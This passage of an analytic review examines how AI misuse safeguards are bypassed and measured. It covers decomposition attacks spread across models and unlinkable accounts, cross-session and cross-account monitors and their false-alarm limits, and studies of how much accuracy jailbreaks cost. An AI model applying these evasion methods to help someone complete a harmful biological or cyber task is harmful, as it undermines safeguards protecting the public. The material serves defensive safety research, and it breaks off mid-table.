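Counting refusals would target retrying more precisely. At p = 2%, an operator gets an average of 49 refusals before the first answer. If the company suspended accounts at the fifth refusal, an operator would have less than a 10% chance of getting an answer before then, and would need roughly ten accounts for each answer. At p = 0.2%, each answer would take about 100 accounts, so consistent refusals are more effective when the company also counts them.

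The published tests mostly leave out the effect of companies detecting repeated questions. Cantor and colleagues ran each question in a separate session, partly so that the companies would be less likely to notice one user repeating it. Their results therefore describe products that had little opportunity to detect repeated attempts.

Counting refusals would also catch some honest users. A model that wrongly refuses a legitimate request will probably refuse it again, so a researcher could reach the fifth refusal as quickly as an operator. A counter that matches only identical wording would miss anyone who changes a few words, so it would need to recognise differently worded requests for the same thing.

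## Splitting a task into harmless-looking questions

Refusal counts miss people whose requests the model never refuses. In a *decomposition attack*, a person divides a harmful task into questions that each look harmless, asks them separately and combines the answers. The model may respond to every question as it should and still complete much of the harmful task.

A model decides whether to refuse each request separately, but here the harm comes from combining the answers, and only the operator sees the combination. Judging single requests better doesn't solve this, because honest people ask many of the same questions for ordinary reasons. A model that refused every question that might contribute to harm would turn many of those people away.

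An operator who splits a task doesn't have to search for a jailbreak, but does have to plan the questions, ask more of them and fit the answers together. The evasion-cost test that Clymer and colleagues proposed would count the time this takes.

### A weak model and a strong one

In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) were the first to show systematically that two models together can complete harmful tasks that neither will complete alone. They paired a strong model that refuses harmful requests with a weak one that seldom refuses but often isn't capable enough to carry them out. They gave the strong model only harmless work, so they didn't have to jailbreak it.

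The table shows some of the success rates. "Alone" means using one model, either by asking it outright or by splitting the task and giving it every part, whichever worked better.

| Task | Weak model alone | Strong model alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs with a deliberate security flaw | Llama 2 70B: 3% | Claude 3 Opus: 0% | 43% |
| The same programs | Mistral 7B: 24% | Claude 3 Opus: 0% | 50% |
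| Hacking scripts | Mixtral 8x7B: 11% | Claude 3 Opus: 2% | 22% |
| Explicit images in unrealistic settings | Stable Diffusion 1.5: 2% | DALL-E 3: 0% | 30% |

Splitting a task achieved little when a single model did every part, because Claude still refused the harmful part and the weak models couldn't do the difficult part. When two models were combined, the weak model also had to be good enough for its share of the work. Llama 2 13B, a smaller relative of the model in the first row, reached only 4% when paired with the same strong model.

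A fourth task was to write tweets that would turn people against a politician, with GPT-4 simulating the people. Combining models improved results by 5% when the tweets had to work on one simulated person and by 33% when they had to work on two at once. This fits the general pattern that a strong model adds more to harder tasks, but GPT-4's simulated reactions are poor evidence of how real people would react.

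GPT-4 also judged the programs and scripts, and another AI model had written the tasks. Jones and colleagues argue that the jump from 3% to 43% is too large for judging errors to explain. A more serious criticism, made in a later benchmark paper, is that newer strong models did not refuse the published example tasks. If a model will answer the harmful request outright, an operator has no reason to split it.

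### Misuse rate and misuse uplift

That benchmark, by Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, measures what the strong model adds. The *misuse rate* is the share of a set of harmful tasks, T, that a model completes accurately under a given kind of attack. *Misuse uplift* is the misuse rate with the guarded strong model, less the rate for the unguarded weak model when the operator asks it directly:

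Δ(T) = r_attack(T) − r_weak(T)

The baseline is therefore a model the operator already has, instead of a web search. Uplift cannot exceed 1 − r_weak, where r_weak is the share of tasks the weak model completes. If that share is 90%, even a perfect strong model could add only 10 percentage points. The effect appears only on tasks too hard for the weak model, and many older safety tests are too easy to show it.

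The researchers had GPT-4.1 write thousands of multiple-choice questions. They kept those that Claude models refused, that weak models usually got wrong, and that three strong models were willing to answer and agreed on. They relied on this agreement instead of checking the answers. About 1% of the questions passed, leaving 50 in biology, and the same process produced 15 in cybersecurity.

A small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B, planned the sub-questions and combined the answers, with up to 12 calls to the strong model per task. The biology results compare splitting with four published jailbreak methods:

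| Strong model | Asked directly | Best of four jailbreaks | Split into sub-questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1% | 19% | 51% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3% | 47% | 46% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15% | 67% | 66% |
| o3 | 31% | 57% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65% | 89% | 82% |

GPT-5's uplift was about 26 percentage points, not the full rise from 1% to 51%. The 1% counts refusals as wrong answers, while the weak model alone scored roughly 25%, about the same as random guessing among four options. When the weak model answered its own sub-questions, it scored between 28% and 33%, so most of the gain came from GPT-5.

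Splitting the task had its clearest advantage over jailbreaks on GPT-5, which refused nearly every question asked directly. But GPT-5 also refused about half of the sub-questions. Some were evidently still suspicious enough to trigger its safety training, and a better plan might have disguised more of them.

Uplift was usually smaller when the operator started with a better open-weight model. Qwen3-235B scored 73% both alone and with help from GPT-5, though help from Gemini 2.5 raised its score to 85%. Llama 3.1 405B rose from 34% to 71% with GPT-5, but its unaided score was low partly because it refused questions. An operator could remove those refusals, and much of the uplift might then disappear. Splitting helps an operator less as open-weight models improve.

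The gain in cybersecurity was modest. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues attribute this partly to the strong models refusing far fewer of these questions in the first place. The size of the effect is uncertain because there were only 15 questions, so each one changes the score by nearly 7 percentage points.

### Whole tasks and newer models

In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested seven AI agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on 253 harmful tasks in simulated workplace systems such as databases and file storage. Six of the agents refused 88% to 96% of the tasks when they received each one whole, but only 6% to 17% when they received it in parts. Splitting the tasks also raised the share they fully completed from at most 2.8% to between 43% and 68%.

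The researchers built these tasks to split well, so the figures don't show how many real harmful projects would also split well. They do show that strong models mattered, since a small Llama model with its refusals removed attempted every unsplit task but completed none.

Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, asked nine models for a phishing kit, used to steal passwords, and an improvised weapon, and varied how they delivered each request. The average success rate was 19% when everything was in one prompt, 26% when the parts came one after another in a single conversation, and 37% when each part had a separate conversation. An attempt succeeded if it met at least half of a list of criteria, so incomplete attacks could count. Separating the parts made no meaningful difference for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

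The largest set of sub-questions comes from *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which split 600 harmful aims into five questions each and put them to eight models. The models answered about 90% in full, partly refused 7% and refused 3% outright. DeepSeek's model refused outright most often, at 11%, and AI judges rated its combined answers comparatively less useful for harm. GPT-5.2 refused 2% outright and 19% in part, and its combined answers were competitive with other models'. This suggests that outright refusals withhold more from an operator than partial ones do, although the two models differ in many other ways. The UK AI Security Institute has also used sequences of benign questions in its fraud tests.

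### Judging requests together

*Stateful monitoring* means judging a request together with earlier ones. If the company can see everything an operator has asked, it can look for the whole project instead of a single harmful question.

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues first tested a classifier, Llama Guard 3, on individual requests. They measured its performance by AUC, the chance that it rates a random harmful request as more suspicious than a random harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Llama Guard 3 scored 0.71 on jailbreaks and 0.60 on the parts of split tasks. Training it on examples of the same attacks raised these scores to 0.89 and 0.76.

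They then had the monitor keep the 30 most suspicious requests from each user and judge them together. With a larger model as the judge, the AUC for split tasks rose from 0.71 to 0.86. But when the researchers set the monitor to catch 90% of the harmful cases, more than 80% of its alarms were false.

Detection is easier when a whole attack takes place in one conversation. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) reported an AUC of 0.95 for monitors that judged an agent's actions. However, every monitor tested was poor at raising its first alarm between the agent's first harmful step and the end of the attack. An alarm after the attack may help the company ban the user, but it can't recover stolen data.

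Isak and Dressman propose keeping a record of what each user has obtained instead of guessing what the user intends. Experts would list the components of known harmful projects, and a monitor would raise an alarm once a user had collected enough of them. Harmless conversations in between would not erase the record. The design works only for projects on the list and assumes that each user keeps to one account.

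A monitor can also compare requests across accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a standard monitor scores each request and software groups it with similar requests from other users. When a group looks suspicious enough, a language model reads the most worrying requests together. The system noticeably delays only about 1% of traffic.

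In tests with 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, this system caught 66% of attacks, while a standard monitor with the same 1.5% false-alarm rate caught 55%. At that rate, the system would refuse users in nearly 15,000 of every million harmless conversations. Its advantage also shrinks as harmless traffic grows very large. Unexpectedly, the system also caught repeated jailbreaks, because attackers reused variants of the same attempt across accounts. Comparing accounts could therefore help against retrying as well as splitting.

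Human investigators can connect requests too, as Anthropic did when it pieced together a 2025 espionage campaign from separate sessions.

### Accounts that nobody can link

All these monitors depend on grouping the right requests. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when the operator uses identities that the company can't connect.

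Suppose three accounts each ask one question. They might belong to one operator who will combine the answers, or to three strangers who will not. If the company's records are the same in both cases, any monitor that relies on those records must treat the two cases alike. It can then stop the operator only by also blocking some honest users who want the same answers. If the monitor also had data on who would receive each answer, it could stop every attack without blocking an honest user, by withholding only the last answer the operator needed.

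If the operator gets one try at each question and nothing distinguishes those requests from honest ones, the lowest success rate the company can achieve is

max(0, 1 − B/D)

B is the expected number of honest requests that the company blocks. D is the number it would have to block to stop every attack. Each harmful task has a question that the fewest honest people ask, and D is the total number of honest requests for those questions across all the tasks.

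For example, suppose there is one harmful task and it needs four answers, which honest users request 50, 40, 30 and 20 times. The way to stop the attack that blocks the fewest honest requests is to refuse everyone who asks for the fourth answer. This blocks 20 honest requests, so D is 20. If the company will block only 1% of the 140 honest requests, B is 1.4. It can then stop the attack 1.4/20, or 7%, of the time, and the operator succeeds the other 93%.

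Sun and colleagues built a test set of 91 harmful programming tasks, along with 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces of software. Stopping every attack would mean blocking 17.5% of those harmless requests. If the company blocks only 1% of them, the operator has a 94% chance of success, according to the formula.

Retries make the trade-off worse. If the operator can try each question R times, and the company blocks a share β of honest requests, the lowest achievable success rate becomes

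max(0, 1 − β / (d × [R − (R − 1)β]))

Here d is D as a share of the honest requests, which is 0.175 in this test set. When β is 1%, the operator's chance of success rises to 97% with two tries and 99% with five, because a company that blocks so few honest requests has to let most attempts through.

The result depends heavily on whether honest users keep the same accounts. If they do, and the operator always uses a new identity, the company can treat new accounts with suspicion. In the most favourable arrangement, this stopped all attacks limited to one try while blocking only 0.8% of honest requests. But with a 1% limit on blocking, the operator's success rate was 37% after two tries and 92% after 16.

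The researchers also tested ten policies, ranging from no defence to a monitor given exact information about what each request would provide. They allowed each policy to block at most 1% of honest requests for the same software and 0.5% of unrelated requests. In the main test, the best policy within both limits let 97.6% of attacks succeed. On kinds of task new to the defences, at least 99% of attacks succeeded on the first try and all succeeded by the second. The monitor with exact information could stop every attack, but only by blocking 22% of the honest requests in the main test.

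One of the ten policies, adapted from the cross-account monitor in Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, stopped nothing. Brown and colleagues had hidden attacks among ordinary coding and web conversations, while Sun and colleagues included many honest users who wanted exactly what the operator wanted. Which result applies depends on the harm. Many honest programmers may need the same ordinary piece of software, but if hardly anyone else asks one of the necessary questions, D is small and the attack can be stopped with little harm to honest users.

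The 1% limit is also stricter than it sounds, because it applies only to honest requests that resemble part of an attack. If 1% of all honest requests were of this kind, blocking 17.5% of them would affect less than 0.2% of honest requests. A company might accept that to prevent a catastrophe, although the burden would fall on people in a few occupations. It could also refuse everyone, every time, an answer to one question the attack depends on. Retrying would not get around this broader refusal, but more honest requests would be blocked.

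The analysis also assumes that the operator can get new identities at any time. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues note that creating accounts takes time and may require separate payment or identity checks. An operator who needs 100 answers from 100 unlinked accounts has to go through this process 100 times. Sun and colleagues therefore recommend reliably linking each person's identities, making new ones harder to obtain, or controlling how people use the answers. All of these measures also affect honest users' privacy or access.

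### How much skill splitting takes

An operator who can choose the right questions, notice what is missing and put the answers together correctly may hardly need the model. Jones and colleagues accept part of this objection. In their account, combining models helps only an operator who couldn't produce the result alone or who wants to automate the work. Experts planned the parts in Isak and Dressman's tests, so the 37% success rate doesn't measure what a novice would achieve.

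But an AI model can do much of the planning. In the biology benchmark, Qwen2.5-7B planned the questions and combined the answers, although it did little better than guessing when it answered the original questions alone. Kothamasu and colleagues used GPT-4o to divide their tasks. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues tested the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on a set of hard security exercises. It solved none in a standard set-up, but 37% to 40% when it directed copies of the stronger GPT-5.2, which never saw the full task.

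However, these tests leave out some of the hardest work. The biology questions came with four possible answers, and the security exercises had a tool that checked whether the system had solved them. Someone planning laboratory work has neither a list of answers nor a tool to check them. Even in the workplace tasks, mistakes in carrying out the work caused 68% to 97% of the failures after splitting, and refusals caused the rest. An expert could correct many of these mistakes, but a novice might not notice them.

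The objection is therefore weak for software, because an operator can let a model make the plan and quickly test the result, but stronger for laboratory work, where testing is slow. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues suggest that a weak model can serve as an inexpensive but imperfect substitute for a non-expert in such tests. However, a model's choices among four listed answers are a poor guide to what a novice would do at a laboratory bench.

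## How good the recovered answers are

An operator who gets past a refusal may still get a bad answer. Jailbreaks often surround the question with long, strange instructions, which can make the model's answer less accurate as well as get past its safeguards. This loss of accuracy is called the *jailbreak tax*. If it is large, safeguards do some good even when they are bypassed, because the operator gets worse help than an ordinary user would.

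This loss is hard to measure on harmful questions. Few people can judge whether instructions for a weapon would work. Even an expert's verdict wouldn't show whether the model would have done better without the jailbreak.

### Teaching models to refuse arithmetic

In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided both problems by making models refuse multiple-choice biology questions and mathematics problems, which were harmless and had known answers. They instructed some models not to discuss the subject and gave others extra training on examples of refusals. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, they had another AI model reword arithmetic problems to mention bombs or drugs, which triggered Claude's own safety training. They compared the results with those for versions about unicorns and magic potions, in case the odd wording alone caused mistakes.

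They then applied jailbreaks and calculated

jailbreak tax = (A_base − A_jail) / A_base

A_base is the model's accuracy before anyone made it refuse. A_jail is its accuracy after the jailbreak, counting only the questions it answered. A jailbreak that rarely works can therefore have no jailbreak tax, as long as the few answers it gets are as accurate as the model's were before.

The study covered eight jailbreaks and five benchmarks, and the largest loss of accuracy was 92%. In one test, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters originally solved 93.9% of a set of grade-school problems. The most damaging jailbreak cut that by 91%, to about 8%. But some jailbreaks barely reduced accuracy, so refusal training had not destroyed the model's abilities. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, the largest loss was 26%.

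The wrong answers could look convincing. For one reworded problem, the jailbroken model wrote a detailed solution but misapplied some pay rises partway through and arrived at 7 instead of the correct 20 kilograms.

Nikolić and colleagues also compared Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. For most jailbreaks, answer quality fell about as much in the more capable models as in the less capable ones. In 2025 it was therefore reasonable to believe that many jailbreaks would keep making answers worse even as models improved.

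### Stronger models lose less

*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, May 2026), a study from Anthropic, found the opposite. The researchers tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, from the small Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6. Experienced testers had developed most of the jailbreaks against real safeguards. The researchers tested Opus 4.6 a second time with its reasoning effort set to maximum.

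The five benchmarks consisted of multiple-choice science questions, mostly about biology. For each jailbreak, the researchers tried ten ways of asking the model to work through the question and kept the best score. The table averages their published results across the benchmarks.

| Model | Accuracy without a jailbreak | Average accuracy with one | Absolute loss (percentage points) | Relative loss |
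|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 61.2% | 40.8% | 20.4 | 33.1% |
| Sonnet 4 | 67.9% | 51.9% | 16.0 | 24.3% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 70.2% | 57.3% | 12.8 | 18.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 77.6% | 68.4% | 9.2 | 11.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | 77.8% | 68.8% | 8.9 | 11.4% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum effort | 83.6% | 76.5% | 7.1 | 7.7% |

The *absolute loss* is the number of percentage points by which accuracy falls. The *relative loss* is the share of the original accuracy that is lost. It is the same as the jailbreak tax in the 2025 study, except that a refusal here counts as a wrong answer. The same absolute loss is a larger relative loss for a model that started with a lower score. A fall from 40% to 30% and a fall from 90% to 80% are both ten points, but the first is a relative loss of 25% and the second of 11%.

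Relative loss can still understate the damage on a multiple-choice test, because guessing gets some answers right. On WMDP Bio, a benchmark of biology knowledge relevant to weapons, Haiku 4.5 fell from 82.2% to 55.1%, a relative loss of 33%. Random guessing among four options would score 25%, so Haiku's advantage over guessing fell from 57.2 points to 30.1, a loss of 47%. Subtracting the guessing score barely changes the result for Opus 4.6 at maximum effort, which lost only 2.1 points.

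Most of Opus 4.6's remaining loss at maximum effort came from one benchmark, CloningScenarios, which asks about complicated procedures for copying DNA. The model's score there fell from 97.0% to 73.2%. On the other four benchmarks, it lost about three points on average, and on one of them it lost none.

The strong models did better partly because they could read the questions. Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks encoded the request, and in a sample of responses the researchers examined, Opus 4.5 could decode several that Haiku 4.5 could not.

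The two studies may also disagree because they tested different jailbreaks and different model families. In the 2025 study, the jailbreaks that reduced answer quality most used another AI model to rewrite the request. If the rewriting loses or confuses part of a question, even a more capable model may not be able to recover it. All 28 jailbreaks in the 2026 study used fixed templates instead. The 2026 study is much better evidence about recent models, but it doesn't show that every kind of jailbreak now causes little loss of quality.

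### The loss that matters to an operator

Both studies compare a jailbroken model with the same model working normally. An operator would care more about how the jailbroken model compares with their other options.

On WMDP Bio, jailbroken Haiku 4.5 averaged 55.1% accuracy. Nikolić and colleagues measured 69.5% on questions from the same benchmark for the smallest open-weight Llama model they tested. The two studies prompted their models differently, so the comparison is rough, but an operator would probably have done better with that Llama model than with a typical jailbreak of Haiku. If so, the accuracy lost to jailbreaking would have cancelled any uplift from Haiku on this kind of question.

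Jailbroken Opus 4.6 at maximum effort averaged 87.8%, compared with 82.8% for the largest Llama model. It also beat an unjailbroken Sonnet 4.5 on all five benchmarks, so an operator would gain more by moving from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.6 than they would lose from jailbreaking it.

Averages across jailbreaks also include many that an operator would have no reason to use, since an operator who can choose will look for one that gets past the safeguards and does little damage to the answers. Most of the 28 jailbreaks failed against Anthropic's current classifiers, and some elaborate ones often succeeded but reduced the model's accuracy by about a third. However, the strongest automated technique reduced the accuracy of Opus 4.6 at maximum effort by only about 2%.

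### Remembering and reasoning

Jailbreaks reduced accuracy more when a question required reasoning. Averaged over all the models, accuracy fell by a relative 12.0% on WMDP Bio, which mostly tests recall, and 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Zhu and colleagues estimated how much reasoning each benchmark required by measuring how much models improved when they worked through a question before answering. The improvement was about 1 percentage point on WMDP Bio and 25 on GPQA Diamond.

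The researchers suggest, but did not test, that handling the jailbreak uses some of the capacity a model needs for reasoning, and that small mistakes then build up from step to step. They call the pattern suggestive because five benchmarks are too few to separate the effect of reasoning from other differences, such as question length. In the 2025 study, harder mathematics did not consistently bring a higher jailbreak tax.

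The gap was also much smaller in absolute terms for the strongest model, Opus 4.6 at maximum effort, which lost 2.3% of its accuracy on WMDP Bio and 5.5% on GPQA Diamond. A company couldn't safely assume that a jailbroken model would fail at reasoning questions.

Jailbreaks may reduce answer quality more on longer tasks. In a preliminary experiment, Zhu and colleagues gave a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training 30 open-ended biology tasks, which it had to complete by searching, using tools and delegating work to copies of itself. Its average score without a jailbreak was 58.6%. Nine jailbreaks reduced that score by 40% on average, to about 35%, with individual reductions ranging from under 2% to over 75%.

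This figure is much less certain than the benchmark results. The researchers told the agent to keep its work in code, as an operator would need to do to avoid a monitor, but it often lapsed into ordinary language. A real monitor would probably have blocked much of that work. On the other hand, the researchers adapted their jailbreaks from ones designed for single questions, and a determined attacker might find versions that impair the agent less. The 40% therefore comes from a first attempt at jailbreaking an agent and may overstate what a more practised operator would lose.

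### Why safety cases shouldn't count on bad answers

Companies have used the jailbreak tax to argue that their models are safe. Anthropic argued in its *Risk Report* (February 2026) that a non-expert making a biological weapon would probably need dozens of answers over weeks or months. It therefore considered jailbreaks that damage a model's answers less worrying, because someone relying on them would struggle to get useful guidance for that long. It said many jailbreaks it had found seemed to damage answers, sometimes severely, though it had done only limited testing.

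Three months later, Anthropic's own researchers, Zhu and colleagues, advised that a safety case for a leading model should not rely on jailbroken answers being bad. Jailbreaks degraded answers less as models improved, and an attacker could already find a technique that barely degraded them. An estimate of this loss that was accurate for Haiku 4.5 would be far too high for Opus 4.6. Anthropic has since released stronger models, and the researchers expect future models to keep even more of their abilities when jailbroken.

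Their advice still allows a company to count a loss in answer quality if it measures that loss by testing a particular model with particular jailbreaks on the tasks it is worried about. The company shouldn't apply an average from older models or from techniques that no longer work. Even a measured loss could become out of date as soon as someone finds a better jailbreak.

The tax was also only part of Anthropic's February argument, which relied mainly on the company's classifiers and the apparent rarity of effective universal jailbreaks. If a jailbreak is hard to find, that difficulty still offers protection even when the jailbreak produces excellent answers.

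The 2026 results also call for caution. The study covered only one family of models, although the researchers expect the trend to hold for others. It also used harmless questions as a stand-in for harmful ones, so it would miss cases where a model might withhold detail when answering a jailbroken harmful request. However, the UK AI Security Institute has found that the prohibited information its jailbreaks recover is almost as accurate as the information a similar model without safeguards would provide.

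The multiple-choice format probably makes jailbroken models look more accurate than they are. In about half of the prompting methods, the model first reasoned about the disguised question and then received the possible answers in plain text, which could help it guess even if it had misread the question. The researchers also used the correct answers to decide which of their ten prompting methods worked best. An operator who doesn't already have the answer couldn't do this, but could practise on harmless questions first, as the researchers did.

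### Who can repair a flawed answer

The tests score each answer unedited, but an expert could replace a wrong step and keep the rest. A novice might not discover the mistake until the project failed, or might never work out which step caused the failure.

A small loss of accuracy can therefore matter a great deal to one person and hardly at all to another. Suppose a project needs ten correct answers and the model's mistakes are independent. Without a jailbreak it answers 92.4% of questions correctly, and with one it answers 87.3%. These are the scores of Opus 4.6 at maximum effort on GPQA Diamond, used here only as an illustration. If the operator notices and corrects a share c of the mistakes, the chance that all ten answers end up right is

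[a + (1 − a)c]^10

where a is the model's accuracy.

| Share of mistakes the operator corrects | All ten right without a jailbreak | All ten right with a jailbreak | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 26% | 43% |
| Half | 68% | 52% | 24% |
| 90% | 93% | 88% | 5% |

The jailbreak reduces the accuracy of each answer by only about 5%, but it reduces the chance of finishing by 43% for an operator who can't correct any mistakes. An expert who catches nearly every mistake has almost the same chance of finishing as without the jailbreak. Some real mistakes would only slow a project down, so the true difference could be smaller.

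The people best able to repair bad answers tend to need the model least. Anthropic accounts for this in its draft scale for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks. A jailbreak scores lower for capability gain if it produces many outputs and only an expert can tell which ones work, because the attacker still has to supply the judgement that the model was supposed to replace. But a jailbreak can still save an expert time. The scale gives its highest capability score to jailbreaks that produce expert-level work, and also to those that greatly speed up experts' work when misuse would have severe consequences.

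The scale also separates knowledge of the subject from skill with AI models. A person may be good at jailbreaking and know nothing about biology, or the reverse. Someone working alone needs both, because they have to get an answer and then repair it. Two people could combine their skills. A novice could also copy a published jailbreak, but would still lack the knowledge needed to correct the answers.

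Models make mistakes even when they haven't been jailbroken. In one test of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic found errors that would have prevented many people from succeeding in the real world. The jailbreak tax adds to these errors. Novices suffer most from both, so they also gain most as models become more accurate and lose less accuracy when jailbroken. In the example, removing the tax would raise the chance of success from 26% to 45% for someone who can't correct mistakes, but only from 88% to 93% for the expert.

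## Novices with several chatbots and biology tasks

Testing a model on its own can't show what a novice will do with its answers. A novice with several chatbots may ask the wrong question, accept a wrong answer, or switch chatbots after a refusal. Two studies from February 2026 gave novices the leading chatbots of mid-2025 and measured how far they got with biology tasks. The chatbots helped a great deal in the study where people worked at a computer, but made no clear difference to who finished in the study where people worked in a laboratory for eight weeks.

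### The study on screen

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 people on computer-based tasks involving *dual-use* knowledge, which can serve research or harm. The researchers came mainly from the data company Scale AI, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and two universities.

Ten participants had mostly studied subjects outside science, such as English, film and communications. Over two months they alternated between working with chatbots and working without them, which reduced the effect of differences in ability. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program in Python. The researchers randomly assigned each to one condition, usually for a single task.

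The eight task sets ranged from questions about laboratory work that had gone wrong to programming and design exercises, with time limits between 90 minutes and 13 hours. People in the chatbot condition could freely use o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and other models, and could put the same question to more than one. Once an hour they could also ask Gemini Deep Research, which searches the web and writes a report. The control group had ordinary web search with AI summaries turned off.

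Chatbots raised scores on seven of the eight task sets. These are some of the average scores:

| Task | Internet only | With chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| One programming task from the Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark | 16.7% | 77.8% |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% |

Experts who had the internet but no AI scored 22.2% on the virology test and 31.0% on the pathogen test, lower than the novices with chatbots. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to 90, so the comparison doesn't show that a novice with a chatbot would beat an expert given the same time.

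### Reading the odds ratio

After statistical adjustment, novices with chatbots were right over 17% of the time and the control group about 5%, which makes the chatbot group roughly three and a half times as accurate. The abstract's figure of 4.16 times "more accurate" is an odds ratio, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so the control group's odds were about 1 to 19, or 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, or an accuracy of about 18%, which fits the study's adjusted figure.

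The odds ratio is this close to the ratio of accuracies only because the control group was so rarely right. If the control group's accuracy is 5%, the confidence interval corresponds to accuracies between about 12% and 27%. Even the low end is more than double the control group's accuracy, so the benefit on these tasks was probably substantial.

### The exception

Long-Form Virology, the 13-hour design exercise, was the only task set on which the chatbot group did no better. Zhang and colleagues think this is because they gave every participant the key scientific paper. A chatbot's help in finding and summarising sources matters much less to someone who already has the best one.

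Refusals might also have contributed. When the researchers gave this exercise to four models without a human user, two refused most or all of the prompts. Participants could switch to a model that answered, so refusals may have delayed them only a little. But the study can't separate the effect of the paper from that of the refusals.

### What the 89.6% measures

Zhang and colleagues also claim in their abstract that 89.6% of participants reported "little difficulty" getting dual-use information despite safeguards. In the results section, they say only that 89.6% gave no indication of difficulty. The difference matters because nobody asked participants whether they had difficulty.

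After each task, participants wrote at least a paragraph about how it had gone. The suggested topics included where they had got stuck and when a chatbot had been unhelpful, misleading or frustrating, but no suggested topic mentioned refusals. A language model then labeled the responses that described struggling with safety filters or refusals. A participant who met several refusals but wrote about something else would count as having no difficulty with them.

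It is also unclear whom the percentage describes. The published percentages are all consistent with a total of 77 for the chatbot group and 68 for the control group, but only 57 people took part. The analysis probably counted some people several times, perhaps once for each task set. If so, 89.6% means 69 of 77 cases, and many of those cases could come from the same ten people.

The automated labelling also applied a separate label, "LLM refusal", to 24.7% of the chatbot group and 22.1% of the control group, which had no chatbots. If the label means refusals by a chatbot, the labelling was badly wrong, but the codebook doesn't define it, so it might cover something else.

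Even a perfect count of complaints would be hard to interpret, because safeguards may not be meant to block many of these questions. Some of the task sets cover general biology or ordinary laboratory skills, and a model that answers those questions has not failed. Other questions are closer to what companies try to restrict. Without separating the two, we can't tell whether participants got past the safeguards or never triggered them. Some participants also had experience testing models or writing prompts, and a few were expert red teamers, who would probably get around refusals more easily than most novices.

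Above all, the study compared chatbots that had safeguards with no chatbots, and no group used the same models with the safeguards removed. Zhang and colleagues still conclude that current safeguards "hardly even mitigate" dangerous use, and Scale AI likewise told the public that refusals appeared to make little difference. If participants using the models without safeguards would have been right 18% of the time, the safeguards removed almost none of the benefit. If they would have been right 40% of the time, the safeguards removed most of it. The observed scores of 5% without chatbots and 17% with them are compatible with both.

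The study does support the narrower conclusion that, whatever the safeguards blocked, novices with chatbots still had a large advantage over people using web search on most of these tasks. That advantage would be much more worrying if the tasks resemble the difficult parts of a real harmful project than if they mostly resemble ordinary biology. The results don't show how often refusals occurred, how long they delayed anyone, or how well the safeguards would have worked against plainly harmful requests. The platform automatically logged most of the participants' queries, so counting refusals in the logs and following what each person did next would be a much better test than searching their comments. Zhang and colleagues suggest that misleading answers deter people more than refusals do, but they did not compare the two experimentally.

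### Did people catch the mistakes?

An operator who collects answers from several chatbots still has to decide which to believe. In the chatbot group, 83.1% wrote that they had checked an answer before using it, and 51.9% expressed doubt about which chatbot to trust. These figures come from the same automated labelling, but here the labelling would miss anyone who checked an answer without mentioning it, so the true share who checked could be higher.

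One participant noticed that Claude and Gemini gave different answers to a virology question and looked for outside sources to settle it. Comparing chatbots this way is sensible, but a user can't tell from a disagreement which answer is right, and models can give the same wrong answer.

Even with checking, participants scored below the best models. On a test of molecular biology, people with chatbots scored 25.3%, while the best model alone scored 49.2%. On LAB-Bench, a set of practical biology questions, the scores were 42.2% and 60.5%. Refusals are unlikely to explain most of these gaps, since the models answered enough questions to score well when the researchers asked them directly. Participants who deferred more to the chatbots tended to do better, which suggests some people replaced correct answers with wrong ones.

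Human judgement appeared to help on one test, Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. People with chatbots scored 27.8%, while the best model alone scored 21.1%. However, the researchers ended that part of the study early because a few participants had found some of the questions online, which might explain part of the difference.

Participants were also overconfident. When they said they were 100% confident, those with chatbots were right about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for the control group. An operator who was similarly overconfident would often act on a wrong answer.

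### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether chatbots help people do physical laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, about half of them from biological fields. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Everyone had four hours of training in using chatbots, then 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, with safety supervision but no technical guidance.

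Participants attempted five tasks that model parts of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used low-risk materials and did not form a complete project. The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Scientists assessed the results without knowing which group each sample came from.

| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and AI |
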